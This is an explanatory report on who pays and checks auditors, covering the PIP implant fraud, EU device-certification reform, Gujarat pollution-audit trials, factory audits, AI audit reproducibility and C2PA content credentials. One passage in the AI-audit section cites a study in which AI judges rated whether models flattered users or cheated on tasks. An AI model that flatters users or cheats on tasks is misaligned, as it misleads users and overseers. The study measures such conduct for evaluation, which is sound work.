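EU laws set broad requirements, and harmonised standards fill in the detail. Private European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request. A manufacturer that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, so authorities treat it as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. (The EU AI Act uses the same arrangement.) The directive in force in PIP's time required notified bodies to presume that a quality system was adequate if it followed the harmonised standards. They still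 had to check that the factory followed its quality system in practice.

### What TÜV Rheinland agreed to check

PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier, in 1997. The Cour de cassation's *Arrêt n° 299 FS-B* (2023), a judgment of France's highest civil court, describes what followed. TÜV approved PIP's quality system that October and renewed the approval three times. In 2003 the EU moved breast implants into class III, so PIP also needed a certificate for the implant's design. It submitted the design on 25 February 2004 and received the certificate 19 days later.

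TÜV certified a design that specified a gel from the American supplier NuSil, but PIP had already been using a different, industrial silicone since October 2002. TÜV's job did not routinely include opening implants to check their contents. TÜV Rheinland maintains in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that its role was to verify the manufacturer's procedures, not to test finished products.

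### Why the visits found nothing

TÜV made eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008 and announced all of them in advance, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017*. The French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin counted 13 checks over a slightly longer period, none of which found a breach of the rules.

PIP's employees hid the unapproved gel only when they knew an audit was coming. Auditors should be able to find a difference between the rules and a factory's daily practice, but PIP could conceal it for a day and resume its usual practice when the auditors left. If a fraudulent factory can do this every time, a patient learns no more about the gel from 13 clean audits than from one.

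The purchasing records were more revealing. PIP deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its database but left its NuSil purchases unchanged. The NuSil purchases fell sharply from 2002 and stopped in 2004, when PIP made about 20,000 of the certified implants, as many as in the previous three years combined. TÜV's auditors had reviewed the purchasing department at audits from November 2004 onwards, and told investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps.

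TÜV argued that the comparison was harder than it sounds because auditors would have had to pick out one gel from the many materials PIP bought, work out how much of it the implants needed, and allow for existing stock and cancelled orders. That is a fair defence for a year in which purchases were somewhat low, but a much weaker one for a year with none. The judges noted that the auditors could have asked NuSil how much gel it had delivered.

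TÜV also cited official figures showing that PIP's implants ruptured about as often as other makers' until 2007, with an increase only in late 2009. If those figures are right, injury reports took seven years to reveal a problem that was visible in the purchasing records within about two years.

The French health regulator inspected PIP on 16 and 17 March 2010 and found unapproved silicone gel. PIP went into liquidation two weeks later, and a court eventually convicted its managers of aggravated deception and fraud.

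### How many women were affected

PIP sold about a million implants worldwide between 2001 and 2010, and about 400,000 women received them, according to Implant Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros* (2024). About 30,000 of these women were in France, where more than 18,000 had their implants removed. The French health ministry had recommended removal as a precaution because the implants could rupture early and the gel could cause inflammation.

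In England, a 2012 review led by Bruce Keogh, the health service's medical director, found that PIP implants were more likely to rupture than others but found no evidence that the gel was toxic. Many women therefore had intact implants surgically removed. They were harmed too, because they would not have needed the operation if the certificate had been reliable.

### The Schmitt ruling

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. PIP was insolvent, so she sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that checking the delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. Two German courts rejected her claim. The appeal court reasoned that TÜV's work served the manufacturer, which needed a certificate to enter the market, and was not meant to protect patients. It also thought that regular announced visits were enough when nothing looked suspicious.

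Germany's federal court asked the EU's Court of Justice how to interpret the directive. In February 2017 the Court of Justice held, contrary to the appeal court, that a notified body's purpose is to protect the people who will use the device. However, it found that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. They had to take "all the steps necessary" only when faced with evidence that a device might not comply. National law determined whether patients could claim compensation if a notified body failed to do so. The German federal court dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017.

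The weakness of requiring certifiers to act only when they have evidence of a problem is that those who check less will find less to act on. The judges barred certifiers from ignoring warning signs but did not say how hard they must look for them. Much therefore depends on whether a record that an auditor had but failed to understand counts as evidence, and French courts have held that it does.

### The French litigation

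French patients had little prospect of compensation from PIP. Its insurance was capped at €3 million, or about €460 for each victim, according to *Responsabilité de l'Etat et dispositifs médicaux*. Thousands of women in several groups sued TÜV instead, and the courts disagreed for a decade.

| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Toulon commercial court | TÜV liable; €3,400 each for about 1,700 women, pending medical assessments |
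| July 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | TÜV not at fault |
| October 2018 | Cour de cassation | 2015 decision overturned; case sent to Paris |
| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court, in another group's case | TÜV liable |
| May 2021 | Paris appeal court | TÜV liable, but only from September 2006 |
| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | TÜV at fault; other questions sent to Lyon |

In the second Aix case, the court accepted claims from 13,456 women and rejected claims from 6,205 others whose documents did not show they had the certified model, according to the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021).

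The criminal courts found that TÜV was a victim of PIP's fraud, as TÜV stresses, but it could still have been careless. In 2013, the Toulon court had already held TÜV liable whether or not PIP had systematically deceived it, according to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*.

In May 2023 the Cour de cassation applied the Schmitt test and agreed that the missing gel purchases were an obvious anomaly that should have led to an unannounced visit, which would have exposed the fraud. But it set aside the finding that TÜV's failures had allowed PIP to use the CE mark since April 2001, because the fraud had not started by then and the lower court itself had dated the audit that should have caught it to November 2004. In a companion case, the Cour de cassation's *Arrêt n° 301 FS-B* (2023) rejected the Paris court's starting date of September 2006 as too late, because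 purchases were already too low before then. These dates matter a great deal to women who received implants in the early years.

The court sent the remaining questions to the appeal court in Lyon, whose judgments the parties could challenge again. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025) report in *Product Liability and Safety 2025* that the Cour de cassation ruled twice more in 2024 that the certifier could be liable for not making inspections that might have detected the defect. That principle now seems settled in France, but it has taken much longer to decide how much TÜV owes and to whom.

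Some women have received individual awards. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reported an average award of €16,555 for one group of 13 women. In January 2024 a court ordered TÜV to pay more than €10 million to 605 of 1,319 claimants, about the same average per person. At that rate, paying all 13,456 women in the second Aix case would cost roughly €220 million.

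Unlike client fees, liability on this scale gives a certifier a reason to risk annoying a client with a surprise visit. But it may also lead certifiers to charge more or stop handling risky devices. It also works slowly. TÜV's auditors missed the discrepancy in 2004, and the courts were still working out the consequences 20 years later.

### The fictitious hip implant

PIP deceived its certifier, so the case doesn't show what a notified body would do if the faults were in the paperwork. In 2012 reporters from the Daily Telegraph and the BMJ, a medical journal, tested this by posing as representatives of an invented manufacturer and seeking approval for a hip implant with metal surfaces that rubbed together. They had modelled it on the ASR, an implant that its maker had recalled because too many failed.

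DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, had introduced the ASR in 2003. *Precaution, governance and the failure of medical implants* recounts that it reached European patients through a claim of "substantial equivalence" to an implant already on the market. DePuy therefore did not have to run new clinical trials. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not approve the hip-resurfacing version.

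According to *The need for action by evaluators and decision makers in Europe*, the reporters showed that a manufacturer could get a substandard implant through the process. Britain's health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, called this a "worrying and completely unacceptable weakness in the regulatory system". The investigation doesn't show how many notified bodies were lax, because the reporters were looking for a lax one. A manufacturer with a bad product would do the same, however, and a certificate from any notified body allowed sale throughout the EU, much as any certificate authority can vouch for any website.

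Suppose there are 75 notified bodies and each has a 5% chance of being willing to approve a dangerous design. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one is willing is 1 − 0.95⁷⁵, or about 98%. Cutting the number of bodies to 58 lowers this only to 95%. If the chance for each remaining body also drops to 1%, the probability falls to 44%. Closing some certifiers therefore does little to stop a determined manufacturer unless the others become stricter.

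### Unannounced audits and joint assessments

The EU began reforming the system in 2013, before it had a new law. The Commission recommended that notified bodies make unannounced visits to manufacturers at least once every three years, and more often for high-risk devices. It also changed how member states designate notified bodies. Until then, a national authority could approve a certifier largely on its own, although patients across Europe would rely on the result. Under joint assessment, experts from the Commission and other member states help inspect the certifier. The number of notified bodies under the old directive fell from 75 to 58 over several years.

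Joint assessment addressed the problem that the fictitious hip had exposed by making it harder for a lenient authority to protect a lenient certifier. The fall in the number of certifiers is consistent with this, but some may have left because the work was no longer profitable.

The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) replaced the directive. The EU adopted it in 2017 and applied it from May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic, according to *Medical device regulation (MDR) in health technology enterprises*. It requires more clinical evidence and makes it harder to claim that an implant is equivalent to an existing device. Manufacturers must tell a notified body if another has refused them. Lead auditors generally may not audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row, which should reduce the familiarity that ISO warns about. For class III devices, auditors must also check,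 where appropriate, that the quantity of materials a manufacturer bought matches the number of devices it made, a comparison TÜV had described as too complicated to expect.

The MDR made unannounced audits compulsory but set the minimum at one every five years, less often than the Commission had recommended in 2013. A manufacturer that began cheating the day after a surprise visit might have almost five years before the next. At PIP's 2004 rate of production, it could make nearly 100,000 implants in that time. The materials check may be a better safeguard than more frequent surprise visits because auditors can do it at every regular audit.

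The manufacturer still chooses and pays the notified body. The reforms left that arrangement alone and put more supervision around it.

### Fewer certifiers and longer waits

Notified bodies had to apply again for designation under the MDR. The first succeeded in January 2019, and only 11 had by February 2020. The number rose to about 50 by 2025, but manufacturers needed new certificates for thousands of existing devices as well as for new ones. By October 2022, according to the Commission, notified bodies had received 8,120 applications under the MDR and issued 1,990 certificates.

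Lawmakers responded by letting many devices with certificates under the old directive stay on the market longer, until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk. This avoided shortages but postponed stricter checks for devices that had passed the weaker ones.

Gemmell (2026), in *MDR and IVDR revision should mean much-needed simplification*, blames the shortage of notified bodies for backlogs, high costs and unpredictable delays, and writes that patients have less access to some devices as a result. Gemmell heads regulatory affairs at InnoScot Health, which helps bring health inventions to market, so she sees certification from the applicants' side. The concern is still serious, because patients can suffer from losing a useful device as well as from using a faulty one, and nobody reports the loss to a regulator as an incident.

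### Has certification made devices safer?

The clearest comparison, which predates the MDR, is a 2016 BMJ study by Thomas Hwang and colleagues of 309 new devices approved in Europe or the United States. Regulators issued safety alerts or recalls for 27% of the devices approved first in the EU, compared with 14% of those approved first in the United States. After adjusting for differences between the devices, the researchers estimated that the rate of alerts and recalls was about three times as high for EU-first devices.

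This suggests that Europe's lighter checks let more faulty devices through, but it does not show how much of the difference was due to private certifiers. The FDA, which reviews devices in the United States, is a public authority, but it also demanded stronger clinical evidence for the riskiest devices. A private certifier applying the American requirements might have done as well. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm, and patients in Europe may have benefited from getting good devices earlier.

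It is harder to say whether the MDR has reduced harm. Devices with old and new certificates have been in use at the same time and could be compared, but manufacturers may have submitted their best-documented devices first, which would make the new checks look more effective than they are. Better reporting can also raise the number of known incidents even as devices get safer.

Registers help because they record how many people have a device as well as how many have a problem with it. A March 2024 order made it compulsory for doctors in France to use the country's breast-implant register. The French medicines and devices regulator, ANSM, examines the effect of this change alongside incident data for 2021 to 2024 in its *Bilan de matériovigilance sur les prothèses mammaires* (2026). A register can show much sooner that one maker's implants are failing more often than the rest, although it cannot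 by itself show whether certification prevented an injury.

*Legal and Regulatory Challenges for Emerging Regenerative Medicine Solutions for Diabetes* reports criticism that the European system burdens manufacturers and still protects patients too little. Both complaints can be true, because a manufacturer can spend a lot of time and money on documents that would not have exposed PIP.

### The proposed revision

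On 16 December 2025, the Commission proposed revising the MDR. According to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, the main changes are an end to fixed five-year recertification, lower risk classes for certain devices, quicker routes for breakthrough products and more predictable timelines for notified bodies.

Notified bodies objected in an open letter to the European Parliament and member states. In *Medizinprodukte*, a July 2026 press release, TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's TÜV companies, warned that the proposal would largely abolish unannounced inspections of production. Its managing director, Joachim Bühler, predicted that people would often discover faults only after a suspicion arose or a patient got hurt. The association has a financial interest, and it said in the same press release that the plans endanger notified bodies' economic basis.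 One of its members, TÜV Rheinland, had also argued in court for years that it had no general duty to make such inspections. But the warning is consistent with the PIP case, in which nothing looked suspicious on the days TÜV Rheinland visited.

An inspection system based on suspicion could work if certifiers had good information. TÜV, PIP's certifier, pointed out in court that it did not receive the incident reports that went to health authorities. In August 2026, according to RAPS's *Euro Roundup*, a trade group asked for notified bodies to get access to Eudamed, the EU's medical-device database, so they could target their checks at the riskiest cases. Access would help with faults that injure people quickly, but it would have helped much less with PIP if the implants' rupture rate did look normal until 2009.

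The Parliament's health committee voted on the revision on 3 December 2026. It kept most of the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Health ministers from the member states agreed their own position five days later, as Sigmalive's *Συμβούλιο Υγείας ΕΕ* (2026) reported. The TÜV-Verband welcomed parts of it but still saw too few independent checks. It suggested reducing the checks and their cost only for manufacturers with a proven record of quality and safety. PIP would have been a difficult case for that rule because, on paper, it had passed every audit for more than 12 years. The Parliament and the ministers still have to agree on a final text.

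## An experiment in who pays the auditor: pollution audits in Gujarat

PIP chose and paid its certifier but also deceived it, so we can't tell from its case how much the payment mattered. Measuring that requires changing the arrangement for some firms at random and leaving it alone for others, which researchers did in 2009 and 2010 with industrial plants in Gujarat, a state in western India.

### The old system

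In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. Most plants in the later experiment hired and paid a private firm to do the audit. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported the readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all considered the audits unreliable, even though the formal rules were strict. An audit firm could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and it risked losing its certification for a false report. A plant that submitted no audit could lose its water and electricity. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while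 proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

### What the researchers changed

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
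- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to these back-checks.

The most accurate half of the auditors then received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

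Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare reported and actual pollution under both systems.

### Readings just below the limit

The legal limit for particles in chimney gases was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. At plants under the old system, auditors and back-checkers reported very different readings.

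| Particle reading, old system | Auditors | Back-checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Below 75% of the limit | 20% | 22% |
| Between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |
| Above the limit | 7% | 59% |

Auditors reported a cluster of readings just below the limit, but the back-checkers did not find one. They would have found it if plants had been doing only as much cleaning as the law requires. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors had made up readings that would pass without attracting attention.

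Across all pollutants, auditors reported readings within the limit 29 percentage points more often than back-checkers did. Pollution varies from day to day, so a single mismatch could be chance, but random variation would not favour the plants so consistently. The figures imply that about a third of the passing readings were false.

The new system cut this gap by about 80%, to roughly five percentage points, and lowered the share of passing readings that were false to about 8%. Some false reporting continued. Auditors still reported 39% of particle readings as just below the limit, where 14% of back-check readings fell.

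Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported fewer passing readings at plants under the new system. The improvement therefore came at least partly from the changed incentives, and not only from better auditors joining the trial.

### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, a 28% fall according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, a research network to which the researchers belong.

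Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the worst polluters accounted for most of it. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. When inspectors found a plant polluting at up to one and a half times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%. An honest audit therefore gave the worst polluters a strong reason to clean up, but gave plants slightly over the limit very little reason to do so.

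### Which change made the difference?

In the trial, the whole package made audits more honest and reduced pollution. The effect of each part is unknown because every plant under the new system got every part. There were too few plants to test the parts separately.

They also doubted that some parts would work alone. Auditors who earned more but faced no checks could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, back-checks would have to counteract the incentive to win business by being lenient. Random assignment would do little if the fee did not cover the cost of measurements.

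Reported pollution under the new system had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus for accuracy began. This suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers introduced it for all the auditors at once, so something else that changed that season could be responsible.

*Outsider Oversight* (2022), which applies the trial to AI audits, credits the greater accuracy to payment from a common pool, a more specific explanation than the evidence supports. Gujarat's own reform did not end payment by the plants either. Since 2015, according to J-PAL, software has assigned auditors at random across the state, while plants pay a fixed cost. The Harvard Gazette's *Pilot project prompts pollution control reforms in Indian State* reports that the guidelines also require someone to double-check auditors' work.

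India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since adopted random assignment in national rules for environmental audits, but left the fees to be set in later guidelines. If the fees are too low, auditors could again have a reason to skip measurements.

### Car owners and lenient testing stations

New York State fixes the price of a vehicle emissions test but lets drivers choose which licensed private garage carries it out. Garages can't compete on price, but they can attract drivers by passing their cars. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year, so a garage that failed a car could lose profitable repair work.

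Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million car tests at 11,423 stations. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles was associated with a rise in the pass rate of slightly under 0.1 percentage points. Because only 7% of cars failed, that rise is equivalent to passing about one in a hundred cars that would otherwise have failed.

Because areas with many garages might have cleaner cars, Bennett and colleagues controlled for each car's make, model, age and mileage, and then made two further comparisons. First, they looked at stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles and so had no customers to lose. Pass rates at these stations did not rise with the number of stations nearby. Second, they compared cars from model years 1996 to 2000 with newer cars. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes, but this also resets its self-checks,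 leaving them incomplete. The test allowed two incomplete self-checks on the older cars and only one on the newer cars, so the older cars were easier to pass fraudulently. Competition raised the pass rate for the older cars and had almost no effect on the newer ones.

Competitors were not randomly assigned to garages, but these comparisons make an innocent explanation much less plausible. They also show that making a test harder to manipulate can reduce leniency even if customers still choose their garage.

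### What factory auditors report

Clothing and electronics brands hire auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. These audits can fail badly. In 2012 a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, weeks after auditors had certified that it met a respected standard for working conditions. Locked exits and barred windows had trapped some of the workers.

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits that one company conducted at 5,819 factories. The average audit reported 6.5 violations. They compared audits of the same factory to estimate how the number of reported violations changed with who paid for the audit and who did it.

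| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations reported |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 0.6 fewer |
| The team included someone who had audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| The best-trained auditor had taken seven more courses | 1 more |
| The team was all female, instead of all male | 0.35 more |
| The team was mixed, instead of all male | almost 0.5 more |
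| The visit was unannounced | 0.2 more (not statistically significant) |

Having the supplier pay lowered the count by about 8%, which seems modest beside the change in Gujarat. The two figures measure different things, but another plausible reason for the gap is that suppliers probably had less chance to shop around for a lenient auditor, since buyers nearly always decided which factories to audit, even when suppliers paid.

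Short and colleagues had no back-checks of the factories, so a team that reported more violations may have been more thorough or just fussier. Their results still suggest that removing the conflict of interest would not make all auditors equally good at finding problems, because training and the make-up of the team mattered too.

### Can anyone repeat an AI auditor's reading?

The back-checks in Gujarat worked because a second team could measure the same pollutant at the same place and compare its reading with the auditor's. Some AI requirements allow a similar check. An auditor can count how often a model refuses a fixed set of dangerous requests, and another auditor with access to the same version can repeat the test. But two honest auditors may disagree about whether a company has assessed its risks adequately, because that is a matter of judgment.

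Carbon offsets are a warning about leaving such judgments to auditors whom the client chooses and pays. An offset project earns credits for emissions it is supposed to have prevented, so an auditor has to judge what would have happened without it. Giles and Coglianese write in *Auditors can't save carbon offsets* (2025) that more than 80% of issued credits might not reflect real reductions. They looked at 95 projects that auditors had approved and others had later flagged for overstating their credits, according to Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025). Because the researchers picked projects already known to be faulty, the sample can't show how often auditors err, or whether they err because of bias or because the question is difficult.

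Honest assessors of AI disagree much more on some questions than on others. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of people used a written scoring guide to decide whether an AI system's response broke a given requirement, and they agreed 86.7% of the time. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors rated the strength of security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score on only 60% of 30 items, though their scores differed by more than one point on just one item. Some of the confusion arose when a document described a security check that the software did not enforce, which is the kind of gap an audit should catch.

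*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes a harder case, in which three urologists read transcripts of 124 consultations and reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful. The paper recommends resolving disagreements about yes-or-no facts, such as whether a note kept an emergency instruction, but recording disagreements about judgment, such as whether the note is complete enough.

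Using AI models as judges does not remove the problem. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) measured agreement among three AI judges on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Agreement was between 0.63 and 0.75 on whether a model had flattered users, cheated on tasks or complied with harmful requests, but no higher than 0.15 on how realistic the test scenarios were.

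Back-checks could still expose a lenient auditor if someone compared many scores. Suppose a second assessor repeats 30 of an auditor's scores and they differ on 12, as a 60% agreement rate implies. If the two are equally lenient, the auditor should give the higher score on about six of the 12. The chance of the auditor giving the higher score on ten or more is only about 2%, provided the disagreements are independent. However, the second assessor might read the standard more strictly. Using several back-checkers would help distinguish that strictness from bias by the auditor, and clearer requirements would reduce the disagreement.

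### What else would have to carry over

AI developers usually choose their own assessors, and many proposals would let them keep doing so. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that lead auditors own no shares in the company they audit, and that auditors disclose conflicts of interest and wait before taking a job with a client. These rules are sensible, but Gujarat's old system also had safeguards while letting plants choose their auditors, and those safeguards failed. The EU's law on large online platforms forbids audit fees that depend on the result, as *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) notes, but an auditor paid a flat fee may still hope for next year's contract.

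*Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) considers letting a public body appoint private auditors. This would reduce conflicts of interest, but it could cause delays and give the auditors less access to sensitive evidence than officials would have. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn how a client works, as auditors of complex AI systems probably do.

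The audits in Gujarat were also compulsory. A plant that was assigned a strict auditor could not legally switch to another scheme or go without an audit, although about 30% of the plants submitted no report in a given year. A vendor seeking a voluntary AI certificate could do either, so if only one private standard-setter assigned auditors at random, it might lose clients to a more lenient competitor. Large buyers or insurers could prevent this by accepting only certificates from schemes that assign auditors.

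Honest audit reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because the regulator punished the worst offenders and the auditors measured the pollution itself. An AI auditor who honestly reports that a company follows its risk-management process has measured something less directly connected to harm.

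## Content Credentials: a consortium standard for the origin of media

A Content Credential is a signed record of where an image, video, audio file or document came from and how people changed it. Anyone with free software can repeat a check on a signed photograph, which is harder to do with an auditor's judgment of a company's risk management. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a non-profit consortium within the Linux Foundation, develops the standard. Its members include camera makers, news organisations, AI companies and the owners of several large social platforms. Those platforms decide whether most people see a credential, and they have often removed it.

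### One photograph, from camera to reader

Suppose a news photographer takes a picture of a flood with a camera that supports the standard. The camera records claims about the file, such as the camera model and the time. It also computes a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the image data. It signs the claims and the hash with a private key and stores the signed record inside the image file, along with a certificate for the key. Websites prove their identity with the same kind of keys and certificates.

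At the newspaper, an editor crops and brightens the photograph. The pixels no longer match the camera's hash, so the editing software adds a second record that lists the changes and refers to the first. The software signs this second record with its own key. The newspaper's website can then show a small "Cr" icon beside the picture. A reader who clicks it sees who signed the file, when, and with which tools.

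To produce that summary, software recomputes the hash, checks the signatures and looks up the certificate. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) distinguishes two good results. "Valid" means nobody has tampered with the file or its record since signing. "Trusted" means the signer is also on C2PA's trust list, which works much like a browser's root store.

The third possible result is that the software finds no credential. The camera may never have attached one, or the credential may have been lost later. Taking a screenshot removes it, as does any program that discards a file's metadata. C2PA acknowledges in its security notes that the design detects tampering but does not prevent someone from removing the credential entirely.

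C2PA recommends backing up the signed record with an invisible watermark in the picture and a fingerprint computed from how the picture looks. If the record is lost, software can find it by matching the fingerprint against a database. Neither backup is fully reliable, because people can sometimes remove or fake a watermark, and fingerprint matching is inexact.

### What a valid credential proves

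A valid credential proves that the holder of a particular key signed certain claims and that the file has not changed since, but not that the claims are true. If the camera's clock was wrong, for example, a valid credential can still record the wrong time.

It also doesn't show that the scene was real. The photographer could have staged the flood or photographed an AI-generated one on a screen. A newspaper could also print a genuine photograph of last year's flood above a story about this year's, though a reader who opened the record might notice the date. C2PA (2025) defines provenance as facts about the history of a piece of digital content, so readers must judge for themselves whether what it depicts is true.

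A credential's usefulness also depends on whether the person sharing the file wants to keep it. A photographer who wants to be believed will try to keep the credential, while someone passing off an AI-generated video as real will try to remove it, which takes one screen recording. Credentials are therefore much better for showing that a photograph is real than for exposing fakes. Yet the AI companies' promises, and the laws that now require marking, mostly concern AI-generated content.

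### How the coalition won members

Adobe, which makes Photoshop, leads the Content Authenticity Initiative, a community that promotes credentials and offers free software for them. In 2021 Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and three other organisations formed C2PA to write the standard, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). Nikon joined both groups that year and says it was the first camera maker to do so.

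Generative AI gave other companies a reason to join. Google, OpenAI and other developers promised the Biden administration that they would build systems to tell users when content was AI-generated, and C2PA had a standard ready. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft now sit on its steering committee. Fortune (2024) reported that TikTok would read credentials on uploads and automatically label AI-generated content from other companies' tools. In 2025 Google released the Pixel 10, a phone that attaches credentials to photographs, and Sony released a professional video camera that attaches them to footage.

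Governments have also endorsed credentials. The NSA, the American signals-intelligence agency, and allied agencies published guidance on them in January 2025. In October 2026, Government Communications' *Content Credentials* announced a trial on the British government's own material.

Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative had more than 6,000 members by the end of 2025, according to its report *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*. C2PA itself lists hundreds. Companies evidently want to be associated with the standard, but membership commits them to very little. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, yet in March 2026 its own AI image generator did not appear to attach credentials.

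### What the conformance programme checks

For about four years, a company could claim that its product met the standard without anyone checking. On 4 June 2025, C2PA launched a conformance programme for products that create or read credentials and for the authorities that issue signing certificates. A product must implement the standard correctly and meet published security requirements before C2PA adds it to a public list.

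By 14 May 2026, C2PA's programme had approved 54 products from 31 companies. More than 120 other companies had expressed interest, and applicants had to queue. Companies outside the programme can still declare that they comply, so C2PA advises buyers to ask them for a demonstration.

C2PA calls its listing an "independent signal". The listing is independent of the vendor's marketing, but C2PA writes the standard, runs the programme and has many of the vendors as members. The programme can establish that a camera signs pictures correctly and that a checking tool reads credentials correctly, but social platforms, where most people see pictures, have no need to apply if they discard credentials.

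### Do platforms keep and show credentials?

In October 2025 the Washington Post made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that the file contained a credential naming OpenAI, and posted it on eight large platforms using their default settings. All eight removed the credential. Only YouTube labeled the video, in a description that viewers had to click to open, and the label said "Altered or synthetic content" without mentioning AI.

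One clip on each platform is a small sample, but a larger test the same month also had poor results. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, made 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on five platforms that had promised to label them. The platforms labelled 169, or 33%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools, while TikTok labelled only videos made with its in-app tool.

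Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools.

| Platform | AI-generated content labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | about 50% |
| TikTok | about a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since October, and Google's tools attached credentials more consistently. Labelling depended a lot on which tool had made the file. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything from OpenAI's models, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. Meta's generator used a simpler, older tag instead. Instagram recognised some of those images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

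Indicator and the Post measured different things. A platform that reads a credential, labels the post and then deletes the credential would pass Indicator's test but fail the Post's. The deletion still matters because a journalist who downloads the video can no longer examine its origin.

Adobe's Andy Parsons, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally. He expected more of them to display it in the coming months. C2PA's chair, Andrew Jenks, told the Post that users must have access to information about how content was made. Brendan Quinn, who runs IPTC, said platforms had the talent to implement the standard "tomorrow" if they made it a priority.

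The platforms' success with OpenAI's files suggests he is right about the talent. But platforms probably have less reason to care than browser makers, whose own users can be exposed to theft if a browser accepts a forged certificate. A platform that drops a label loses very little, and may even keep viewers the label would have put off.

Even platforms that handled credentials perfectly could label only the content that generators mark. The Post found that the version of Sora for software developers added neither a credential nor a visible watermark. YouTube adds a disclosure when a credential indicates that AI made the entire video, so a real video with one fabricated scene might not get one.

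### Laws that require marking

The European Union and California have turned part of this voluntary system into a legal duty.

| Start date | Law | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | EU AI Act | Providers of generative AI systems new to the market | Mark output in a machine-readable format |
| 2 August 2026 | California | AI providers with more than a million monthly users | Add hidden marks, offer visible ones and provide a free detection tool |
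| 2 December 2026 | EU AI Act | Providers of generative AI systems already on the market | Mark output in a machine-readable format |
| 1 January 2027 | California | Large online platforms | Detect provenance data and make it available to users |
| 1 January 2028 | California | Makers of new cameras and other capture devices | Offer users the option of a hidden mark |

EU lawmakers gave existing systems four extra months, until December (Lewis Silkin, 2026). They published the change on 24 July, nine days before the duty would have applied, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The grace period has now ended, and Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Content in circulation before August needs no mark, as Cobalt notes, though the Commission recommends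 adding one where feasible.

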